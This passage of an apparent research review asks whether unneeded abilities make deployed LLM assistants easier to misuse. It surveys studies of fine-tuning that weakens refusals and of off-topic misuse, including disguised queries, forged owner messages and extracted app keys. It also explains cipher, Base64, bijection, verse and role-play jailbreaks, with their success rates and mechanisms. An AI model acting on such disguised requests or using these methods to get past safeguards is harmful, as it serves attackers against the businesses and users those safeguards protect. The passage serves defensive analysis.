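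Training on one narrow task therefore looks much safer than the 2023 results suggest. But a narrow subject isn't enough to make training safe, since Code-Alpaca is entirely about programming and still did harm in most cases. The three harmful datasets share a form, in which someone gives an instruction and the model carries it out. The furniture shop's records of helpful conversations with customers would probably be closer to that form than to a maths exam.

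Qi and colleagues had suggested that the damage might occur because the model forgets its safety training or because learning to be helpful works against learning to refuse. Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the original model. At the end of the request, the same probe separated the two kinds about as well in all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

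The change appeared a few steps later, at the last position before the answer begins, where versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, against 87% for the others. So the models seem to have kept the information that a request was harmful but become less likely to turn it into a refusal. This is good evidence against simple forgetting, although the probe can't show that the change caused the weaker refusals. The probe was also less accurate on harmful requests from other collections.

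Other evidence on narrow tasks is less reassuring. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on MedQA, harmful requests succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 33% to 38% of the time, depending on the test set. Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same medical questions and found compliance of at most 1.4%. Differences in how the model was trained could explain a gap this large, given how much the training settings affected Qi and colleagues' results. The choice of examples matters too. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) picked out unusual but harmless samples that were particularly damaging to safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), in its review of earlier work, cites a result by Betley and colleagues in which misalignment spread well beyond a narrow training task, although that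 task, writing insecure code, was not harmless.

### Specialist models compared with general ones

Finished specialist models give a more realistic test than short training runs, especially when compared with the general models they came from. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using three-turn Japanese conversations that gradually push a model towards breaching medical ethics. On a safety scale from 1 to 10, the general model Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, and II-Medical-8B, a medical model built from it, scored 4.50. The drop was bigger for the larger pair of models, from 6.40 to 4.85.

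Those are only two pairs from one family of medical models. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts in the hospital robot simulation and found no significant overall safety benefit from the medical training. That result is milder, but still disappointing for anyone who expected a medical model to be better at refusing to harm patients.

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 2,635 requests that violate professional codes in law, finance and medicine. Several of the law and finance specialists were the least safe. Legal models often treated an unethical request as a client's question and suggested a workaround, which resembles the effect of professional context that Hung and colleagues found. But the study didn't pair the specialists with their base models, and many of the specialists had only about 7 billion parameters. A finance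 model and a medical model did relatively well, as did Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model trained specifically for safety, which came close to GPT-4o. These results suggest that safety training explains more of the differences than specialisation does.

### Adding a speciality without removing anything

Someone who thinks breadth matters can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that it comes from models that were narrowed badly. II-Medical-8B's developers added medical training to a general model, and nothing suggests they removed its other abilities. The same is true of the models that Cao and colleagues trained on maths or programming. These experiments compare a broad model with an equally broad one that has an extra speciality and, in many cases, weaker refusals, rather than with a narrow model. A fair test would remove the unneeded abilities, keep the refusals intact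 and measure how well attacks work.

The reply can also apply to the other arguments. A refund scam may need only the job's own abilities, but a cipher can still help an attacker who wants a phishing page. Training a component without general instruction-following may reduce the confusion between instructions and data, and that is a form of narrowing. The shop could also use a separate guardrail with broad knowledge to recognise attacks, while the assistant that handles orders has very little knowledge.

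This seems right as a criticism of the experiments. It is less useful to the furniture shop, which can easily fine-tune a general model but can't easily remove abilities from one. If fine-tuning, the usual way to specialise a model, tends to leave its abilities in place and sometimes weakens its refusals, the shop may be safer with the original general model.

### Where the two views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence could settle:

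1. **Do real attacks use abilities that the job doesn't need?** If breadth matters, ciphers, verse and role-play should get results that plain requests can't. If it doesn't, attackers should do about as well with ordinary conversation.
2. **Are more able models easier to hijack?** A more able model may understand and carry out an injected instruction more reliably, or it may be more likely to notice that the instruction doesn't belong there. This question is about capability level, so even a clear answer would bear only indirectly on breadth.
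3. **Does making a model narrower make it harder to attack?** A useful test has to separate the effect of losing abilities from the effect of losing refusals.
4. **What limits the damage when an attack succeeds?** It could be the model's abilities or the permissions that the shop gives the assistant.

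## How easily narrow assistants are put to unrelated work

Off-task use is the attack that most clearly depends on abilities the job doesn't need. If the furniture shop's model couldn't write Python, no visitor could get a free script from it. So for this attack, unneeded abilities make an assistant easier to exploit almost by definition. The open questions are how often assistants do unrelated work, how much it costs the businesses that run them, and whether an assistant that writes code for strangers is also likely to fail in worse ways.

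### Off-topic questions, plain and disguised

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 single-purpose agents, including a bank helper, a medical appointment scheduler and a human resources helper, on 20 open-weight models. Each agent's system prompt gave its role, the requests it should handle or refuse, and a stock reply for anything out of scope. Each agent received 50 questions related to its job and 3,351 unrelated questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as physics and law.

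The agents received every off-topic question both as a plain exam question and in a version that a Llama model had rewritten to look like the agent's ordinary business without changing the answer. For example, a probability problem might reach the bank's agent as a query about accounts.

Lei and colleagues report that models failed to refuse 12.24% of the plain questions and 70.72% of the disguised ones. These headline figures don't quite match their detailed results, in which the twelve models compared across families failed to refuse about 30% of the plain English questions and 74% of the disguised ones. The headline figures are closer to the averages for the larger model in each family, about 12% and 68%. By any of these figures, disguising the questions eliminates most of the refusals.

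To rank the models, the researchers combined three rates into one score. Qwen-3 235B, for example, accepted 99.05% of the questions that belonged to its job. It refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic questions and 28.70% of the disguised ones, which average 64.01%. The score is the harmonic mean of acceptance and average refusal:

2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything. But the score overrates agents that are fooled by disguised off-topic questions. An agent that answered every proper question, refused every plain off-topic one and answered every disguised one would still score 66.7.

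| Model | Job questions accepted (%) | Plain off-topic refused (%) | Disguised off-topic refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99 | 99 | 29 | 78 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 96 | 99 | 16 | 72 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 88 | 99 | 46 | 79 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 98 | 60 | 9 | 51 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 82 | 19 | 1 | 17 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 74 | 37 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100 | 70 | 4 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100 | 25 | 2 | 24 |
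| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 98 | 63 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 8 | 78 | 60 |

Larger models mostly did better, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model refused more disguised questions than the 235-billion one, though it also refused more legitimate questions. Llama-3.3 70B refused far more plain questions than Llama-3.1 8B, but both answered nearly all the disguised ones. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering had mixed effects. It cut the 32-billion model's refusals of plain questions from 97% to 38%, but raised the 30-billion model's refusals of disguised questions from 24% to 93%. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps models find reasons to accept a disguised request, but that doesn't explain why the 30-billion model refused more of them.

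The models differ mainly in capability level and training. All are general models that attempt much the same range of tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is surely no narrower than Llama-3.1 8B. Yet one refused 99% of the disguised questions and the other refused 2%. Off-task use requires a model to have an unused ability, but the breadth of its abilities explains very little of how easily a visitor can reach that ability.

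The wording of the system prompt explains some of the rest. When Lei and colleagues expanded the prompt from its first paragraph to all eight, Qwen-3 30B's refusals of plain questions rose from 30% to 82%, and of disguised ones from 3% to 24%. Adding a short reminder after the user's message to go back to the system prompt helped some models much more. It raised Llama-3.3 70B's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of the questions it was supposed to answer. But with the same reminder, Gemma-3 27B accepted only 37% of the questions it was supposed to answer.

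Qwen-3 235B refused 62% of the disguised questions in Hindi, against 29% in English. The higher rate in Hindi may be surprising, because safety training covers some languages thinly. The researchers wrote the disguises in English and then translated them, which may have made them less convincing.

Someone who disguises homework questions to get free help from a bank's agent also gets slightly worse answers. Llama-3.3 70B answered 83.5% of a set of plain exam questions correctly, but 71.3% when they were disguised as banking queries. A good score for refusing out-of-scope requests doesn't make an agent secure. Lei and colleagues also show ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answering an out-of-scope coding request after it was rewritten further.

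### Developers who restrict abilities instead of building them

*Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have changed what an application developer does. A traditional developer writes code for each feature, so a program can do only what somebody built. A language-model app developer starts with a model that can already do nearly everything and has to restrict the abilities the app doesn't need.

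They call the set of tasks left over the app's capability space. Take a base model *M*, a set of intended tasks *T*, and the constraints *C* that the developer adds. For a task *t* in *T* and a suitable input *a*, the chance of completing the task should be above zero:

*P*<sub>*M*</sub>((*a*, *t*) | *C*) > 0

For any task outside *T*, the chance should be zero whatever the user types. A system prompt can hardly meet that standard, since the model keeps its other abilities. The definition is more useful as a description of the developers' goal than of how their assistants actually behave.

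Zhang and colleagues name three ways in which the boundary can fail:

- **Capability downgrade** makes the app do its own job badly. A job applicant might add text to a CV that leads a screening tool to recommend him although he isn't qualified.
- **Capability upgrade** makes the app do another app's job, as when a translation tool writes code. This is off-task use.
- **Capability jailbreak** gets past both the developer's limits and the model's safety training, so that the app will do any task at all.

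Downgrade doesn't depend on unused abilities, because the attacker only corrupts work that the app is supposed to do. The researchers tested it on six small open models, using 2,790 ordinary cases and a copy of each with misleading text added. The added text produced wrong answers in 24% of cases for the best model and 36% for the worst.

For the other two, the researchers took the 50 most popular apps on each of four platforms: OpenAI's GPT store, ByteDance's Coze, Baidu's AgentBuilder and the independent platform Poe. Some apps were no longer available, which left 199. The researchers gave each app tasks from 20 categories, such as education, weather and programming, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the app completed them. Human volunteers checked a sample of GPT-4o's decisions and agreed with 94% of them.

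The widely quoted figure of 178 affected apps out of 199 (89.45%) is the number that completed at least one malicious task after the researchers rewrote it with known jailbreak techniques. That is a much lower bar than doing "any task at all". For off-task use, the figure is 144 apps (72.36%), which includes only apps that could do tasks from at least 15 categories. Seventeen apps carried out malicious tasks with no rewriting. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the developers' prompts were the cause, and confirmed on test apps that an instruction never to refuse a user can override the model's safety training.

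Some apps did stay within their jobs. One ran a fixed ten-question IQ test and wouldn't depart from it. Another generated an image no matter what the user typed. Apps like these, which limit inputs or outputs much as conventional software does, rarely did anything outside their own category. Other apps relied on the model to check whether a message was on topic, and users could often persuade it to let other messages through. The furniture shop could limit inputs for returns by using a form, but not for a chat window meant to answer any question about sofas.

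Of 11,176 prompts that developers had made public on AgentBuilder, 43.41% contained no restrictions on what the app should do. To test whether limits help, the researchers took an unrestricted prompt and built two apps from it on each platform, one with the original wording and one with explicit limits modelled on a well-written prompt. They repeated this five times. The limits reduced the number of out-of-scope tasks the apps performed by between 5.3% and 80%, depending on the platform and model. On AgentBuilder, an app that had performed 15 of 21 kinds of unrelated task performed only 3 with the new prompt. The same wording was much less effective with Claude 3 Haiku on Poe. Since each pair of apps shared a model, this is good evidence that instructions can greatly reduce off-task use without changing the model's abilities.

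### Chatbots on websites and in phone apps

Chatbots on ordinary business websites look rather different from those in app stores. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a chatbot without much technical knowledge. They found the plugins on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 by April 2025. They recovered 219 system prompts from 300 sites that used the most popular plugin, and 97% of the prompts included an instruction to turn away questions outside the bot's scope. About three quarters were small variations on ready-made templates, so the site owners may not have thought of the restriction themselves.

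Whether the instruction works depends on how firmly it is worded and on who appears to be speaking. Kaya and colleagues built a simulated sales bot for a water bottle company and tried to make it write a short Python program, using eleven commercial models and three system prompts. The weakest prompt only told the bot to be a helpful sales agent, a stronger one banned unrelated tasks, and the strongest specifically banned coding. When the attacker could send only ordinary user messages, the bot wrote the program in 11 of 110 attempts under the weakest prompt, ten of them with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and never under the two stronger prompts.

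But eight of the plugins, in use on about 8,000 sites, had a flaw that made these defences much weaker. The visitor's browser sent the whole conversation back to the server with each message, and the server never checked whether the visitor had altered it. An attacker could invent earlier replies from the bot and, with seven of the plugins, add instructions that appeared to come from the site's owner. Forged owner instructions got the five OpenAI models to write the program in 98% of attempts with the weak prompt, 62% with the stronger one and 24% with the specific ban on coding. The maker of the most popular plugin fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

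These success rates for ordinary messages are far below the 70% in Lei and colleagues' study, but the tests are hard to compare. Kaya and colleagues used simple attacks that announced a change of role, and deliberately avoided more advanced ones. Lei and colleagues hid each request inside an apparently normal question, which a model may well be less likely to refuse than an abrupt announcement. Disguise doesn't help with every model, though, as Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 78% of Lei and colleagues' disguised questions but only 8% of the plain ones.

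Phone apps add another problem because attackers can take them apart. Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (*LM-Scout*, 2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models and got around at least one restriction in 127 of them. The restrictions included payment requirements, length limits, system prompt protection and topic limits. They got around the topic limits in 28 of the 46 apps that had them. For example, a maternity app that wouldn't discuss programming supplied a standard search program when the user claimed to need it for tracking her periods.

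The researchers then built a tool that looks for such weaknesses automatically and ran it on 2,950 apps. For 120 of them (about 4%), it produced a working script that gave free access to the model on any subject. But the tool often failed because it couldn't reach the chat screen. When people did that step by hand for 40 apps, the tool exploited 18 more.

Many of these attacks didn't require prompts designed to manipulate the model. Some apps contained the secret key that the developer uses to pay for the model, and anyone who extracted it could send requests directly, leaving out the developer's system prompt and any restrictions in it. All 22 keyboard apps that used a particular software kit had this flaw because their developers followed sample code that embedded the key. The model's general abilities make the key worth stealing, but the theft is possible because of an ordinary mistake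 in handling passwords.

### What free-riders cost

The best-known incidents caused more embarrassment than financial loss. In January 2024, a customer of the parcel company DPD who couldn't reach a human got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed a faulty system update and corrected the problem, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026). The poem is a clear case of off-task use, since it had nothing to do with delivering parcels.

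A month earlier, a visitor had persuaded a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Tahoe for $1. The dealership didn't honour the deal. This case is closer to that of the customer who wants a refund on forbidden terms than to DPD's, which it often appears beside. Discussing car prices is the bot's job, so taking away its ability to write poems or code wouldn't have prevented the agreement.

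In March 2026, people noticed that the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering bot would answer programming questions. One developer worked out how the bot communicated with Chipotle's servers, and another, Rob Dezendorf, used that work to connect the bot to a popular coding program. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, the company quickly changed the bot to block this, but Dezendorf had also published a guide to doing the same with other large companies' bots, including Home Depot's and Expedia's.

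Businesses usually pay for a model by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, for both what the model reads and what it writes. Zhang and colleagues paid $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written for GPT-4o mini. At those prices, a 1,000-token Python script costs the furniture shop about $0.0006 to write. A program that uses the bot as a coding assistant all day costs the shop more, because it sends long files back and forth. If the bot reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million in a day for one user, the shop pays $1.50 + $0.60 = $2.10. A thousand such users would cost it $2,100 a day, and more with a more expensive model.

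The evidence on losses varies just as widely. CX Foundation thought Chipotle had risked spending a lot on tokens, while a law professor told Gizmodo that the company's costs weren't meaningfully affected. Neither gives a figure. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research that put one app's loss at $259.20 a day, and an estimate by the security company Sysdig that stolen access to models could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. One developer ignored the researchers' warning for months, then replied that attackers had struck and the app had lost money.

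The bill depends mainly on how many requests an outsider can send. The furniture shop could cap the length and number of each visitor's messages, and enforce the caps on its own server, where visitors can't tamper with them. Free-riding would then cost the shop very little, even if the model still wrote Python on request. The caps wouldn't stop a visitor from getting a rude poem out of the model and sharing a screenshot, since that takes only one message.

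### Whether straying predicts worse failures

Lei and colleagues argue that off-task use signals a wider failure of an agent's safeguards. They say that an agent which answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", and that a model that can't follow an obvious rule about staying on topic shouldn't be trusted with complicated rules about refunds. If off-task use only wasted tokens and caused some embarrassment, it would be a weak reason to worry about unused abilities.

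This is plausible, because both kinds of rule come from the system prompt. One of their experiments offers some support. They gave the human resources agent a disguised question that it was likely to answer, then tested it again in the same conversation. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate on further disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%, and Phi-4's fell from 67% to 8%. So one lapse seems to make others more likely. However, the later questions were also harmless exam questions, and the study didn't test whether the agents became more willing to break a refund rule or help with a crime.

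Lei and colleagues' example of a serious failure also gives little support to their argument. They cite Air Canada, which lost in small claims court after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that was no longer available. The chatbot was doing its job of discussing the airline's fares, so a bot that refused every physics question could have made the same mistake.

Other results suggest that staying on topic and refusing harmful requests are fairly separate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 49 of the 50 apps from OpenAI's store could do unrelated work in at least 15 categories, but none of the 50 carried out a malicious task when asked openly. On AgentBuilder, only 27 of 49 apps reached that 15-category threshold, yet 47 could be jailbroken, so at least 20 apps were below the threshold and still vulnerable to jailbreaks. These counts can't rule out a connection, because the platforms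 use different models and an app below the threshold may still do quite a lot of unrelated work. But they make it hard to treat off-task use as a reliable warning sign for jailbreaks.

Kaya and colleagues have more direct evidence on the misuse of tools. They gave their sales bot a tool for sending notifications to staff, and tried to make it post a suspicious link in a channel that the whole company reads. Attacks through ordinary user messages succeeded in about 37% of attempts with the weak system prompt, and the two stronger prompts made no real difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku never wrote the forbidden program in response to these messages, but it posted the link every time. A shop that tested this model only with requests for Python would have passed it, and missed the attack that could send staff to a phishing site. This doesn't contradict Lei and colleagues, who accept that staying on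 topic isn't enough to make an agent safe.

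## Ciphers, verse and other requests that only an able model can read

Getting a phishing site from the furniture shop's assistant is harder than getting a free Python script. The model's developer trained it to refuse such requests, so the visitor needs a version of the request that the model understands but doesn't decline. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why such versions exist, and researchers still use its terms.

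### Two ways for safety training to fail

In a competing-objectives attack, the attacker writes a request that sets a model's training to continue text plausibly and follow instructions against its training to refuse. For example, the attacker might tell the model to begin its answer by eagerly agreeing. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and refusals rarely come after such an opening in the text the model learned from. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 7 of 32 test requests under this attack, but to only 2 when Wei and colleagues replaced the eager phrase with a plain greeting. Role-play attacks partly exploit the same conflict.

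Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model has an ability that its safety training did not cover. Models learn language from a much larger and more varied collection of text than the one used for safety training. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 had apparently learned to read Base64, but its safety training probably included few or no harmful requests written that way.

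When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%, compared with 3% and 0% in plain English. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of the Base64 requests, but 91% of its responses were unclear because it generally couldn't read the requests.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's weaker abilities blocked some attacks but didn't make it a safer model, because an attacker could choose others. One popular role-play attack worked on 97% of the requests against it, compared with 75% against GPT-4. For all three models, each of the 32 requests got through with at least one of the attacks.

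Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it. They also doubted that scaling alone would solve either problem, because a bigger model still has conflicting training objectives and gains new abilities that safety training has to cover. GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow requests in ROT13, a code that shifts each letter thirteen places, but they thought a later model might be able to.

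### Coverage instead of breadth

This suggests a third view of the furniture shop's problem. Let *A* be the set of requests that a model can understand and carry out, and let *S* be the set of requests on which its safeguards work. A jailbreak needs a harmful request that is in *A* but outside *S*. People who worry about unused abilities want to shrink *A*, while people who put safety training first want to enlarge *S*. On the coverage view, either approach can help, but only if it shrinks the gap, *A* ∖ *S*, so removing an ability that the safeguards already cover does not help.

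Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) describe the gap similarly in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. A model learns about far more in its early training than the examples used for safety training can cover. They add that some areas get a few safety examples but not enough, so an attacker can get past the safety training with small changes to a request.

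The gap can include abilities that the job needs, such as understanding the past tense. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) treats rewording a harmful request in the past tense as a case of mismatched generalisation. Developers can't include every rewording in the training data, so a model has to generalise from a few examples of each harmful behaviour. It needed examples in both tenses to make its refusals more robust. Any furniture assistant has to understand the past tense because most complaints are about something that has already happened.

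If the coverage view is right, greater ability should make a model easier to break when its safeguards lag behind, but not when they keep up. Researchers have found examples of both.

### Codes that weaker models can't learn

Base64 is a crude test of how ability affects safety, because a model either knows it or doesn't. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) taught models new codes whose difficulty they could adjust. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, here from each letter to another letter or a number. They generated a mapping at random, explained it to the model with ten example translations, and then sent a harmful request in the code. They could make a code harder by changing more letters or using longer replacements.

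When the code changed only a few letters, the two cheapest models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, understood the requests and often refused them. As the code got harder, they refused less often and gave more harmful answers. At the hardest settings, they couldn't learn the code and produced nonsense. A code therefore has to be hard enough to get past the safeguards but easy enough for the model to use.

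The researchers then ran the attack on 320 harmful requests, choosing a suitable difficulty for each model and trying many random codes per request. A language model screened the answers, and people removed the false positives. For comparison, the researchers also tried eleven encodings from earlier studies, counting a success if any of them worked:

| Model | Random codes (% of requests) | Codes tried per request | Eleven earlier encodings (% of requests) |
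|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82 | 20 | 40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78 | 20 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 20 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 36 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 40 | 28 |

These results give little support to Huang and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are more severely jailbroken. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most vulnerable, but Haiku, the weakest of the three Claude models, was more vulnerable than Opus. GPT-4o was less vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini even though it faced more codes. The conclusion rests mainly on a smaller experiment that used 35 requests and six codes of varying difficulty per request. There, the most able model in each family had the highest peak jailbreak success rate, and the code that worked best on it also did the least damage to its general performance. The stronger models therefore gave harmful answers more often, and those answers were probably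 of higher quality.

In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways*, Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) put 50 harmless and 50 harmful questions to Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, both in plain English and as lists of numbers standing for letters. They told the models to answer the coded questions in the same code, without decoding them first. Asked in code for the capital of France, the 8B model repeated a greeting over and over, the 70B model answered "Paris" and the 405B model gave a full sentence. The larger models responded less safely to the harmful questions.

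This is a cleaner comparison than one between different companies' models, but it covers only one model family and one code. Goldstein and colleagues also saw the change over time. Their first attempts, in May 2023, failed because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 couldn't handle the encoded messages. By late 2024 they could get harmful answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other leading models, though they report individual conversations rather than success rates.

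It is less clear why the codes work. Mismatched generalisation would explain it, since safety training can't include codes that someone makes up on the spot. Huang and colleagues prefer an explanation they call computational overload, in which translating takes up so much of a model's limited computation that it gets worse at everything else, including recognising harm. If they are right, adding coded requests to the safety training may not help much, and an attacker might be able to replace the code with some other demanding task.

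### Harmful requests in verse

A furniture shop's AI model seems to have little need for poetry. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 harmful requests as poems in English and Italian and sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. They also had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test into verse. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8% for the prose versions to 43% for the poems. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample.

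Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models resisted better than larger ones from the same family. Their detailed results are mixed:

| Smaller model / larger model | Unsafe answers to 20 poems (%) | Unsafe answers to 1,200 converted requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano / GPT-5 | 0 / 10 | 1 / 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 / Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 / 35 | 1 / 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite / Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 / 100 | 65 / 67 |
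| Qwen3 32B / Qwen3 Max | 70 / 90 | 69 / 55 |
| Grok 4 Fast / Grok 4 | 45 / 35 | 36 / 34 |
| gpt-oss 20B / gpt-oss 120B | 65 / 50 | 23 / 9 |

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google products fit the pattern, although GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 differed by only two handwritten poems. The Grok and gpt-oss models showed the opposite, and the result for Qwen depended on which poems were used. Which company made a model mattered far more than the model's size. Verse raised the rate of unsafe answers by 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 62 for DeepSeek's.

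Bisconti and colleagues hypothesize that some smaller models did better because they may not understand the request behind a metaphor, or because they may refuse when a request confuses them. The study can't confirm either explanation because its judges sorted answers only into safe and unsafe. A model that took a poem about a baker's oven literally and replied with a cake recipe would count as safe, just like one that recognized the harmful request and refused.

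*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that poetic skill isn't the main issue. The one model they studied, Qwen3-14B, gave unsafe answers to 10% of prose requests and 47% of poems. They took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests and added or removed one poetic device at a time. Removing the rhyme turned 5 of the 30 poems' unsafe answers into refusals. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven cases this was because a rhyming synonym had replaced a suspicious word. Putting the suspicious words back into the poems made a difference, while replacing them with fairly neutral ones didn't.

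Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that no single device explains the effect. Many small oddities of style add up, and the poems avoid words that safety training taught the model to react to. This part of the study used only 60 prompts, but it suggests that verse is just a convenient way to avoid those words, and that a prose paraphrase that also avoids them could work even on a model that is bad at poetry.

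Larger models can also comply more often with harmful requests in plain language. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that the rate of unsafe answers in the Gemma 3 family rose from 6.2% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 8.6% at 4 billion and 15.6% at 12 billion, then dipped to 14.5% at 27 billion. One test was a request, in ordinary English, for ways to pressure a colleague into taking the blame for someone else's mistake. The smallest model refused, while the largest gave a strong disclaimer and then detailed instructions. A larger model may therefore answer a harmful request written as a poem for reasons other than its better reading ability.

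### What models can and can't decode

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* that models can read very few ciphers. They asked five models to decrypt 278 texts in each of nine ciphers, and scored the output from 0 to 1 by averaging three measures of how closely it matched the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 on the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, and 0.98 on Morse code. It scored only 0.07 on Bacon's cipher, which is also simple but much rarer in writing, and 0.12 on the harder Vigenère cipher. GPT-4o did nearly as well as Claude on Caesar and Morse, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 0.19 and 0.09 on them.

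Maskey and colleagues conclude that models can decrypt only the ciphers that appear in their training data. They gave one example per cipher and no key, so the models had to recognise the method. This result is consistent with the success of random codes, because Huang and colleagues told the models exactly how the code worked. An attacker can always do that, because he wants the model to understand him.

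Working out an unknown code is harder. In *Rashid* (2026), a model had to undo a letter substitution without knowing the original language, and it consistently guessed English when the text was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. *ALICE* (2025) gives examples of ChatGPT 5 failing to solve a cryptogram and sometimes inventing words. These failures don't protect a model much from jailbreaks, because an attacker has no reason to set such puzzles.

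### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The 2026 evidence is mixed. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) taught newer models letter-swapping codes through the prompt alone. With the best settings, the attack worked in all five attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 and all five on Gemini 3 Flash. It worked in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though those answers contained little detail and often broke off. GPT-5.5 complied in one of five attempts and usually refused, writing its refusals in code, but it complied every time when Rivasseau combined the code with another known technique.

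Three older or smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, produced only vague text or gibberish. Rivasseau infers that the attack needs a sufficiently powerful model. But the difficulty of the codes may partly explain these failures, since Huang and colleagues had already jailbroken GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than GPT-4.1, by adjusting the code to suit it.

All these attacks depended on turning off the models' reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. With reasoning on, the models first translated the request into plain English, and the code no longer got around their safety training. This supports the coverage view, because the model can read the code either way, but only with reasoning on does it turn the request into a form that its safety training covers. Rivasseau notes that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, doesn't let developers turn its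 reasoning off, which should block this version of the attack.

A much larger test suggests that some models now resist most ready-made disguises. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports roughly 50,000 attempts on each of two models using static obfuscation, meaning disguises that don't adapt to the model's replies. Only 80 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%) produced answers that at least four of five judges ruled harmful. These are rates per attempt, so the chance that at least one disguise works for a given request is higher. These models can surely read more than GPT-4 could in 2023, yet static disguises work on them far less often than Base64 did on GPT-4, so greater ability doesn't have to mean a bigger gap.

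Attackers still use ciphers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 involve ciphers. Changes of style also still work, as *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) reports for single messages that borrow from literature and philosophy. In the study of Anthropic's models, persuasion in plain language succeeded in 3% of attempts on Opus 4.8, far more often than the disguises did. It succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on the newer Fable 5.1, against 0.42% on Fable 5, so a new release can be more vulnerable than the one before it.

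### Filters that can read the disguise

A guardrail may need to be as able as the model it protects, but that wasn't enough when Huang and colleagues tested it. They used three models to check the messages going into and out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without a guardrail, the code attack succeeded on 73.8% of requests with six tries. GPT-4o-mini cut that by 9 percentage points and blocked 12% of harmless requests. Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack, but only because it blocked almost everything, including 96% of harmless requests. When Sonnet guarded itself, it blocked no harmless requests but cut the success rate by only 10 points.

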